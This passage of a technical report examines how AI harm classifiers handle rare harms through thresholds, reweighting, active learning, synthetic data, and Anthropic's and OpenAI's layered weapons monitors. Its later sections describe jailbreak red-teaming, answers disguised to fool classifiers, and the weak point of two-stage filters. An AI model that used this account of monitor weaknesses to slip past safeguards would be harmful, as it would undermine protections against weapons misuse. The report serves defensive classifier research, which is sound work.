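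The formula needs accurate probabilities, which guard models may not provide. *PAM* (2025) found that two versions of Google's ShieldGemma reached their best F1 at thresholds of 0.14 and 0.17. If a classifier's probabilities are inaccurate but it still ranks messages well, a developer can try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost (Ling and Sheng, 2008, *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*).

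### Rebalancing the data instead

A developer can also leave the threshold alone and change the training data. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how many harmless examples the data should contain for a fixed threshold *p*<sub>0</sub> to act like a desired threshold *p*\*. The developer multiplies their number by:

[*p*\* / (1 − *p*\*)] × [(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>0</sub>]

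With a fixed threshold of 0.5 and a desired threshold of 0.01, the first factor is 1/99 and the second is 1. Training would then use all 478 threats in Jigsaw's data but only about 1,607 of the 159,093 comments without one. Weighting each non-threat comment by 1/99 should have the same effect without discarding any data.

Many developers balance the classes one to one, which under Elkan's rule amounts to treating a missed threat in the Jigsaw data as 333 times as bad as a false alarm. That weight comes from how rare threats are in the dataset, so an equally rare but mild category would get the same one. Lombardo and colleagues warn that correcting imbalance for its own sake may not reduce total cost when errors on the rare class are no more costly than other errors.

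Elkan recommended training on the data as given and then moving the threshold. He analyzed Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, but not neural networks. Bayesian classifiers model each class separately, so changing the proportions of the classes in the training data alters only their estimate of how common each class is. Decision trees split the data in nearly the same way whatever the proportions. However, the usual pruning methods can reduce a tree to a single rule that assigns everything to the common class, so he advised against pruning.

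### What a weight does to the scores

Suppose a developer trains a logistic model and multiplies the loss on every threat by *w*. Among messages with the same features, a share *p* are threats. The weighted loss is lowest when the model's odds for those messages are *w* × *p* / (1 − *p*), so:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln *w*

The weight raises every message's log-odds by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. With a weight of 333, the shift is about 5.8. The baseline score for Jigsaw threats rises from 0.003 to 0.5, and the score for the comment containing "kill" rises from 0.19 to 0.99. This is exact only for a model flexible enough to match the true probabilities. A simpler model has to make some errors, and weights can change where it makes them.

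Medical data fit the formula closely. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues trained logistic models to diagnose ovarian cancer in women with a tumour. Of the 2,695 tumours in the training set, 518 were malignant, so balancing the classes should raise the log-odds by 1.44. When they balanced the data in three different ways, the models' log-odds were too high by 1.32 to 1.50, compared with an error of at most 0.06 without balancing.

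AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 throughout. At a threshold of 0.5, the unbalanced models detected about 30% of the cancers. Balancing the data raised this to 69–75%, and so did lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training set.

The shift in scores can itself cause harm. A balanced model overstates every patient's risk, and by the study's measure of benefit, a clinic that referred everyone with a predicted risk above 30% would have done worse than one that referred nobody. In moderation, a developer might balance the Jigsaw data and then also apply the 0.01 threshold. This would weight misses more heavily twice, so the system would treat a miss as roughly 33,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

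The developer can avoid this by subtracting ln *w* from the log-odds after training. According to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), this kind of correction fixes the probabilities after undersampling, which deletes common examples. It fails after SMOTE, which adds synthetic rare examples, because SMOTE also changes what the rare class looks like.

### The main methods

| Method | What it does | Problem it addresses |
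| --- | --- | --- |
| Class weights | Multiplies the loss on rare examples | Common examples dominate the average loss |
| Oversampling | Copies rare examples | The same, and batches that contain no rare examples |
| Undersampling | Deletes common examples | The same, at the price of lost information |
| SMOTE | Creates new examples between similar rare ones | Overfitting to exact copies |
| Focal loss | Shrinks the loss on examples the model already gets right | Easy examples drown out hard ones |
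| Class-dependent margins | Pushes the boundary further from rare examples | A boundary that fits a few rare examples too tightly |
| Logit adjustment | Corrects the scores for how common each class is | Scores that favour common classes |

Focal loss multiplies an example's usual loss by (1 − *q*)<sup>γ</sup>, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. With γ at 2, an ordinary comment that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence keeps a ten-thousandth of its loss, while a threat that the model gave a 10% probability of being a threat keeps 81%. Because the weighting depends on difficulty, focal loss helps rare classes only to the extent that they are harder.

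The best-known version of class-dependent margins, proposed by Kaidi Cao and colleagues in 2019, makes each class's margin proportional to one over the fourth root of its number of examples. For Jigsaw, threats would get a margin 4.3 times as wide as that of other comments.

Logit adjustment has two forms. After training, a developer can divide each class's probability by that class's share of the training data, which moves the threshold. Or the developer can add the logarithm of the share to the class's score during training and leave it out afterwards. The network then has to learn a higher score for the rare class to make up for its small share.

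### Tests on abusive language

Zhang and colleagues compared many of these methods by fine-tuning BERT on eight datasets of abusive language, three times for each method. The table shows the F1 averaged over classes, with equal weight for each class, and then over datasets.

| Method | Average F1 | Datasets improved, out of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 74.0% | – |
| Oversampling | 74.6% | 7 |
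| Focal loss | 74.5% | 7 |
| Undersampling | 74.2% | 3 |
| Class weights | 74.1% | 4 |
| Dividing by class share | 73.8% | 3 |

The best gain is about as large as the variation between repeated runs on a typical dataset. Rare classes gained somewhat more than the average. On a Twitter dataset with 6% hate speech, oversampling raised F1 for hate speech from 40.5% to 43.6%, while the average over all three classes rose by 0.9 points. Copying rare examples until the classes were equal led to overfitting, and the best ratio was usually about half the original imbalance. Focal loss also worked best when it was mild. With γ at 0.2, the most common best value, the comment classified with 99% confidence would keep 40% of its loss.

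Dividing by class share did worse than no correction, but this is weak evidence against moving the threshold to a tuned value. Zhang and colleagues applied the division as a fixed formula, while they tuned the settings of the other methods on validation data. The formula also aims to treat all classes as equally common, which isn't the same as maximising F1.

### Tests with tuned thresholds

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, did tune the thresholds, using data separate from the training and test sets. He ran four kinds of model on 45 tasks, 30 of them artificial and none of them text. The table shows the average gain in F1 over the same kind of model with no correction and a threshold of 0.5.

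| Model | Tuned threshold alone | SMOTE and tuned threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |
| Average | +0.059 | +0.076 |

SMOTE has the better average only because of the neural network. For the other three models, adding SMOTE gave slightly or clearly worse results than tuning the threshold alone. Class weights didn't help those three either. Weights and a tuned threshold together gained 0.055, compared with 0.067 for the threshold alone.

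The neural network's large gain matters more for moderation, since modern harm classifiers are neural networks, but the gain may be due to how this network was trained. Musayev's software normally stops training when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves. On very imbalanced data, accuracy is near its maximum from the start, so training may have stopped before the network learned much about the rare class. SMOTE would prevent this early stop.

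Larger studies of medical risk have found no such benefit. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained several kinds of model, including a neural network, on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing lowered AUROC by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.010 with SMOTE, and it made the probabilities less accurate. The outcomes occurred in 1.85% to 35% of cases, so none was as rare as threats in the Jigsaw comments.

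### Weights that wear off

In large neural networks, weights may not move the threshold if training goes on long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that counted errors on one class up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the networks labelled about the same share of test images as dogs for most of the weightings.

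Weighting has less effect as training continues because a large network can eventually classify every training example correctly. After that, it can reduce the loss only by making its scores more extreme, and the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. The boundary moves towards the middle of the gap between the classes, so its position depends on where those examples lie. A weight of 256 is equivalent to a fixed shift of 5.5 in the log-odds, which matters less as the scores grow. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the mathematics in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments with consistent results.

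Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, partly restored the effect of reweighting the loss. Deleting examples also changed the predictions, and reweighting did not undo that change. They suggest undersampling as an alternative when the dataset is large, but a developer with 25 threats could keep only 25 harmless comments to balance the classes.

The finding applies less strongly to guard models because developers usually stop fine-tuning after three or four passes through the training data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Weights probably still work in ordinary fine-tuning, but the size of their effect depends on when training stops, so a developer who sets a cost ratio of 99 can't assume that the finished classifier reflects that ratio.

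### Guard models and severity

Recent guard models use some of these methods, but mostly to correct imbalance. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five classifiers on pairs of prompts and answers, of which 3.6% were harmful, and treated all harms as one class. They tried six strategies on each classifier and kept the one with the highest recall on validation data, using F1 to break near-ties. They chose oversampling for two classifiers, class weights for Llama Guard, focal loss for one and ordinary training for one. They published scores only for the chosen strategies, so the size of the differences is unknown. Recall also rises whenever a classifier flags more, so this rule may have favoured strategies that raised scores across the board without better separating harmful pairs from harmless ones.

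*SafeVision* (2025), a guard model for images, weights its training loss, but by type of word. Words that state the verdict count for more than words that describe the picture.

Other developers build severity into the labels. *BingoGuard* trains a model to predict the level of severity as well as whether an answer is harmful. Its macro-averaged F1 on the levels was 23.9 points higher than that of GPT-4o, which was given only five examples. Tan and colleagues' Singaporean classifier gives two probabilities for some categories, one that the harm is at least at the lower level and one that it is at the higher level. All categories have equal weight in training, but a service can take severity into account without retraining by applying a much lower threshold to the higher level.

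The closest test of true severity weights comes from Ferzana's robots. The table shows a logistic model's results on near-misses and more serious events.

| Method | High-severity recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced classes | 85.1% | 14.3% |
| Standard model with a moved threshold | 91.8% | 23.7% |
| Severity weights | 98.5% | 33.3% |

Each gain in recall came with more false alarms, so the table doesn't show whether severity weights work better than lowering the threshold by a comparable amount. The small advantage mentioned earlier, at equal false positive rates, was of one version of severity weighting over another. With severity weights, AUROC for all failures fell from 0.943 to 0.934. That could still be worthwhile if the model ranked grave failures better and mild ones worse.

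Severity weights can make that trade in a guard with a single "unsafe" score. Suppose one message has a 2% chance of being a death threat, and another has a 10% chance of being an insult. A guard trained without weights scores the second message higher, so no threshold can flag the first without also flagging the second. If training counts a missed threat as 25 times as bad as a missed insult, the first message should score about 0.34 and the second 0.10. A guard with a separate score for each category doesn't need weights in training, because the developer can multiply each probability by the category's severity afterward.

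### Evidence that would decide between weights and thresholds

Weighting and resampling raise recall at the default threshold, which helps customers who receive only a verdict from someone else's guard and can't adjust the threshold. Critics reply that the developer could have moved the threshold instead and kept the probabilities accurate. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2013) proves that, given enough data and under mild conditions, both approaches reach the best possible average of the recalls on the two classes, so any lasting advantage has to come from limited data or imperfect training.

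In the experiment by Juuti and colleagues, copying the 25 Jigsaw threats did raise BERT's AUROC, which changing the threshold cannot do. On credit-card data with 0.17% fraud, Musayev's gradient boosting model had an AUROC of 0.791 without correction and 0.972 with SMOTE. Resampling made up for poor training there, but a better choice of model made it unnecessary, since an uncorrected random forest had the best F1 on those data, 0.861 compared with 0.842 for gradient boosting with SMOTE.

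To settle whether severity weights improve a harm classifier, researchers could train the same model on the same data with and without the weights, several times each. They would then use separate data to set each version's threshold so that all had the same low false positive rate, and compare recall on each severe category. If the weighted versions had higher recall, the weights would have improved how the classifier ranks examples. If recall was the same, lowering the threshold of the unweighted classifier would have been enough.

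The data used to tune the threshold would also need to include many real threats. Musayev found that the benefit of tuning a threshold peaked at 0.120 when there were 15 to 40 common examples for each rare one, and fell to 0.045 when there were more than 100. He suggests that the tuning data then held too few rare examples to locate the best threshold reliably. With so few threats, weighting could appear better than threshold tuning merely because the threshold was badly chosen.

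## Collecting examples of rare harms and building dedicated classifiers

Adjusting weights and thresholds makes better use of the examples a developer already has. A developer can also get more examples by searching real traffic or by having a language model write them. OpenAI did both in 2022 for its moderation model. Since then, companies have built classifiers that each cover one dangerous domain, such as chemical or nuclear weapons, and have relied heavily on generated text to train or test them.

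### OpenAI's search through its own traffic

In active learning, the current model helps choose which messages people label next, so that labellers spend less time on obviously harmless ones. Markov and colleagues drew a large random sample of OpenAI's traffic, masked personal information and scored every message with their latest model. They then selected messages in three ways:

- completely at random, so that part of the training data kept the proportions of real traffic
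- at random from the messages that scored above a threshold for a category, since these were likely to be harmful
- from the messages that scored closest to 0.5 for a category, where the model was least certain

When they combined the three streams, they weighted each group of similar messages by the square root of its size. A group of 10,000 messages would count ten times as much as a group of 100, instead of 100 times as much. This kept the largest groups from crowding out the rest.

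To compare this method with random sampling, the team ran the same procedure twice, choosing messages with the three streams in one run and at random in the other. Each run began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 production messages, and the team chose about 2,000 of them for labelling and added the labelled messages to the training data for the next model. The last two columns of the table show the estimated number of examples that 6,000 labels would yield.

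| Category | Share, random sampling | Share, active learning | Increase | Examples, random | Examples, active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17× | 89 | 1,532 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12× | 33 | 385 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21× | 29 | 595 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17× | 15 | 256 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10× | 14 | 145 |
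| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18× | 10 | 185 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21× | 5 | 111 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22× | 2 | 40 |

Threatening hate, the rarest category, had the largest increase. Finding 40 examples by random sampling would have taken about 134,000 labels. But 40 is still very few. At a prevalence of 0.03%, each pool of 500,000 messages would contain about 150 examples of threatening hate, and each round of selection found only about 13 of them.

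AUPRC rose more with active learning than with random sampling in all eight categories. Markov and colleagues report up to tenfold improvements for rare categories, although a score can rise tenfold only if it starts at 0.1 or below.

Like sampling by score band, active learning can miss threats that the model scores near zero. Those threats can only be selected through the random stream, where about one message in 3,300 contains threatening hate. Active learning therefore mostly finds more of the kinds of threats that the model already partly detects. Diversity sampling, which favours messages unlike those already chosen, might help, but the team did not try it because of the computation it requires.

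### Public, synthetic and production data

In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues tested which kind of training data helps most. They started with about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, then 60,000 labelled messages from OpenAI's own traffic. The table shows AUPRC on production messages, averaged over three training runs. The last column is for a model trained on labelled public data and unlabelled production messages.

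| Category | Public | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and production | Public, with unlabelled production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 | 0.730 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 | 0.369 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 | 0.529 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 | 0.453 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 | 0.759 |
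| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 | 0.491 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 | 0.281 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 | 0.643 |

Adding production messages improved the scores in every category, and self-harm improved most. The quantity of data can't be the main reason, because the synthetic set was larger and barely helped with self-harm. Adding the synthetic set made the score for graphic violence worse.

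The synthetic examples had a narrower purpose. The team built them from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap with either a group of people or an object such as a "black blanket". This taught the model that neither a group's name nor a negative word is hateful on its own. The templates helped the model detect hate, as expected, but they would not be expected to help it detect self-harm.

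The last column suggests that much of the weakness of public data came from its differences from OpenAI's traffic. In domain adversarial training, a second network is trained to distinguish public text from production text using the classifier's internal representation. The classifier is trained to make this difficult while still recognising harm, so it has to rely on features that the two sources share. With 100,000 unlabelled production messages, this method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the team had labelled production data, it raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632.

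Threatening hate ended with a slightly higher score than hate in general, but that score may rest on only about two threatening messages if the 5,500 validation messages were a random sample. With two such messages, ranking both above every harmless message would give an AUPRC of 1, and ranking one harmless message between them would lower it to 0.83. Averaging three training runs doesn't remove this problem, because all three were tested on the same messages.

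A validation set chosen by active learning might have contained nearly 40 such messages, but its mix would have differed from that of real traffic. The improvement in all eight categories with production data is better evidence for the remedy than the score for threatening hate.

### When generated text helps

Active learning needs a working model to start from, and OpenAI had trouble finding public datasets to train one on self-harm and graphic violence, so the team asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to write the first examples. For self-harm, each prompt combined random details, such as the narrator's age, the type of text and a word that had to appear. For categories that still had very few examples after several rounds of active learning, the team showed GPT-3 real harmful examples, asked for more and had people label the results. Markov and colleagues report a "nontrivial" improvement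 from this but give no figure.

In another test, adding generated examples without human labels made the model worse. The team generated twice as many examples as it had in its labelled training set and labelled each one based on its prompt. A text counted as harmful if the prompt had asked for harmful text, regardless of what GPT-3 wrote.

Earlier studies had found that generated data helped, and Markov and colleagues suspect this is because those studies began with only a handful of labels. The experiment by Juuti and colleagues fits this explanation, since they had only 25 threats and adding unchecked GPT-2 sentences raised recall for all four of their classifiers. Generated text seems most useful when a developer has almost no other data, and errors in its labels matter more once the developer has good data.

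A classifier trained on few examples can also learn to flag harmless phrases. OpenAI's training data had 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", and 17 of them were harmful, so the model sometimes flagged the phrase by itself. To find such mistakes, the team deleted words from training examples until the model's score fell below 0.8, then examined the words it had relied on. About 97% of these were unsafe. The team used synthetic examples to correct some of the rest, which is a more limited use of generated text than replacing real data.

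### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions

A company may find almost no real examples of the most severe harms. Anthropic addresses this by writing down what it wants to block and having language models generate examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for stopping universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a chatbot to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field.

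The system starts with a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model that was trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse then writes questions and answers covering both kinds of content. Further steps translate and paraphrase these texts or add known jailbreaking techniques. The classifiers' training data also includes harmless conversations from outside contractors.

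Anthropic trains two classifiers on the generated examples. One reads the user's question, and the other reads the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. When a new danger emerges, the company can change the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for anyone to attempt the harm.

The team tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false refusals. For example, false refusals could rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Harmless conversations are plentiful, so a developer can measure false refusals well even when real attacks are too rare to measure recall.

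Anthropic tested two versions. The first was a prototype, which an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking for rewards of up to $15,000. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons, but nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten and drew out even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product.

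The second version, for chemical weapons only, was far more practical. It blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. Across 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, although the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. It required 23.7% more computation.

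This version provided the evidence of practicality, but it had faced only automated tests, not a team of human attackers. The strongest evidence of security came from a different system, which refused too much.

### A cheap filter before a strong check

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that came closer to meeting both demands. Further testing had shown that attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

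To reduce computation, the team first screens each exchange with a linear probe, which uses learned weights to combine numbers that the chatbot already computes as it writes. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

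Anthropic ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. More than 99% of escalated exchanges therefore passed the stronger check.

An invented example shows why this reduces false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million messages, 100 of them dangerous. The first filter catches 95% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 5.5% of the harmless ones. The second classifier catches 95% of the dangerous messages it receives and wrongly flags 0.8% of the harmless ones.

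| | First filter alone | Filter, then strong check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous messages flagged | 95 | 90 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 54,995 | 440 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 17% |

The two false positive rates multiply, so the overall rate is 5.5% × 0.8% = 0.044%. The first filter can have a very low threshold because a false positive at that stage uses some extra computing but doesn't block anyone. The first filter also raises the share of dangerous messages among those the second classifier sees, from one in 10,000 to about one in 580.

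The weakness of this design is that the recalls multiply too. The second classifier can't catch anything the first one misses, so the first needs very high recall. Running the second classifier on every message would avoid this loss, but it would then use about 18 times as much compute.

Simple arithmetic reproduces the eightfold saving in compute that Cunningham and colleagues report. An earlier version filtered messages with a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the strong check, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. It therefore used about 0.43 of a strong check per message on average. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average falls to about 0.055.

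The next table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
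| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence that the newest design is the most secure. If the oldest and newest designs were equally secure, there would still be about a 15% chance that the newest had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities. The three newer designs together do look more secure than the oldest, since a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. But the attackers' skill and rewards may also have differed between tests.

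Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Most of that drop didn't come from the two-stage design, because the older kind of system refused only 0.073% when the team rebuilt it for this comparison.

The probe seems to offer more than savings, since combining it with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone. Its mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' mistakes did with each other. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. Experts working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

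### OpenAI's monitors for biology

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first has a simpler task. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model compares the chatbot's answer with a list of threats and blocks the answer if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the chatbot's internal activity and can pause an answer while the reasoning model checks it.

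A topic is probably easier to recognise than an intention. An indirect question about growing a dangerous virus still mentions biology, even if nothing in it suggests harm. A topic filter could therefore send the second stage many of the indirect requests that Karne found guard models miss. It would also send ordinary biology homework, so the second stage has to distinguish the two reliably.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the chatbot with its safeguards on. The chatbot refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. It therefore missed about half as many harmful requests as the earlier model but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones, so part of the improvement may come from stricter rules.

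These figures count the chatbot's own refusals and evasive answers as well as blocks, so they don't show how much the monitors contributed. The recall is lower than the 90.5% that general guards averaged on CBRN requests in BELLS-O. OpenAI's safeguards may not be worse, though, because BELLS-O left out borderline requests and SecureBio's requests may have been harder.

A later test gives more direct evidence that the classifiers can add protection. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of the model with its biological classifiers off rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. Every variant with full production safeguards refused the same task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request on the test even with those classifiers off.

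OpenAI trains the chatbot's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. The finding about GPT-6.2 supports this approach, but it also means tests of the complete system could have hidden the chatbot's weakness.

No classifier can tell a researcher from a poisoner when both use the same words. OpenAI partly addresses this by asking for information about the user. Its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme gives approved organisations answers that the general public can't get, with monitoring still in place. It can also review the accounts of users who repeatedly seek dangerous help, since a series of questions can reveal more than any single one.

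### A nuclear classifier tested on synthetic prompts

Secrecy makes nuclear weapons a particularly difficult case. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, could not share classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. In August 2025, the two organizations announced a classifier they had developed despite these restrictions.

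NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated test prompts of both kinds. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic and the NNSA repeated this process to improve the classifier. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

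The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which implies that nearly three quarters of them were worrying. If there were about 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless. By the rule of three, a classifier with no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag nearly 4% of similar harmless conversations.

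When Anthropic used the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic during a period of news about the Middle East, it wrongly flagged some conversations that only discussed current events. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations and reviews them together, correctly identified these as harmless. This step helped by adding context, whereas the second check in Anthropic's weapons classifiers uses a more powerful model.

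The detection rate may also overstate how well the classifier works in practice. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the NNSA's list was the basis for both training and testing. A high score therefore shows that the classifier learned the signs on that list, but people seeking a weapon might not show them.

Outside the test, some of Anthropic's own testers sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing about the classifier, and it flagged them. This is useful evidence that the classifier works in deployment, but someone with a real plan would have more reason than a tester to sound innocent. Anthropic could hardly measure recall on real plots, because it may never have seen one.

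### Trained classifiers and written policies

A developer may not need to train a dedicated classifier if a general model can read a policy and apply it, which is the purpose of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. However, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better. It suggests training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks.

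Even large models have difficulty applying several policies at once. In an internal OpenAI test, a model got credit for a text only if it labeled the text correctly under every policy, so the scores are lower than accuracy on any single policy would be. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. OpenAI's internal policy-reading model did best, at 52.2%.

Reading a policy and reasoning about each message also takes time and computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal model should check. In some cases that model runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, and the company can still step in if the model detects something unsafe.

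OpenAI's advice is hard to follow for the rarest harms. Even at the 0.67% rate that active learning achieved, finding 10,000 examples of threatening hate would require labeling about 1.5 million samples. A policy-reading model is therefore more practical for a new or very rare category, at least at first. Anthropic combines the two approaches by generating examples from written rules and then training a faster classifier on them.

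### Whether generated examples add variety

Generating thousands of examples helps only if they vary in the ways real ones do. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, tested this with images of injuries. They had 362 pictures of 211 subjects, all actors or medical dummies with simulated wounds. Four hours of setup and photography typically produced 8 to 16 usable pictures, while the image generators they ran themselves could make at least 2,000 per class in under 48 hours of computing time on a single chip.

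The researchers expanded each class to 2,000 training images and trained classifiers on five tasks, such as recognising severe bleeding or a head injury. Without added images, the classifiers always predicted the most common class. Several image generators improved on this, but none consistently beat AugMix, which randomly alters the existing images.

Some generators nearly copied the training pictures, and others produced impossible anatomy. The least obvious problem was that many convincing pictures showed clean, well-lit wounds from good angles, which a classifier could recognise more easily than real wounds covered in dirt. Similarly, a language model could write threats that are more explicit than the ones people send.

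Text classifiers may benefit more from generated data because language models are trained on many threats and a great deal of chemistry, whereas the injury pictures differed greatly from the images that most generators are trained on. In the 2025 study by Sharma and colleagues, detection generally improved with more generated text and more ways of altering it. In the 2026 study, however, the probe stopped improving after training on about a quarter of the available data. A probe is a very simple classifier, so a larger classifier might have kept improving.

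Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on data that looks more like real traffic. For weapons, this would probably reduce false refusals more than it would raise recall, because real traffic contains many questions from students and very few genuine attempts to build a weapon.
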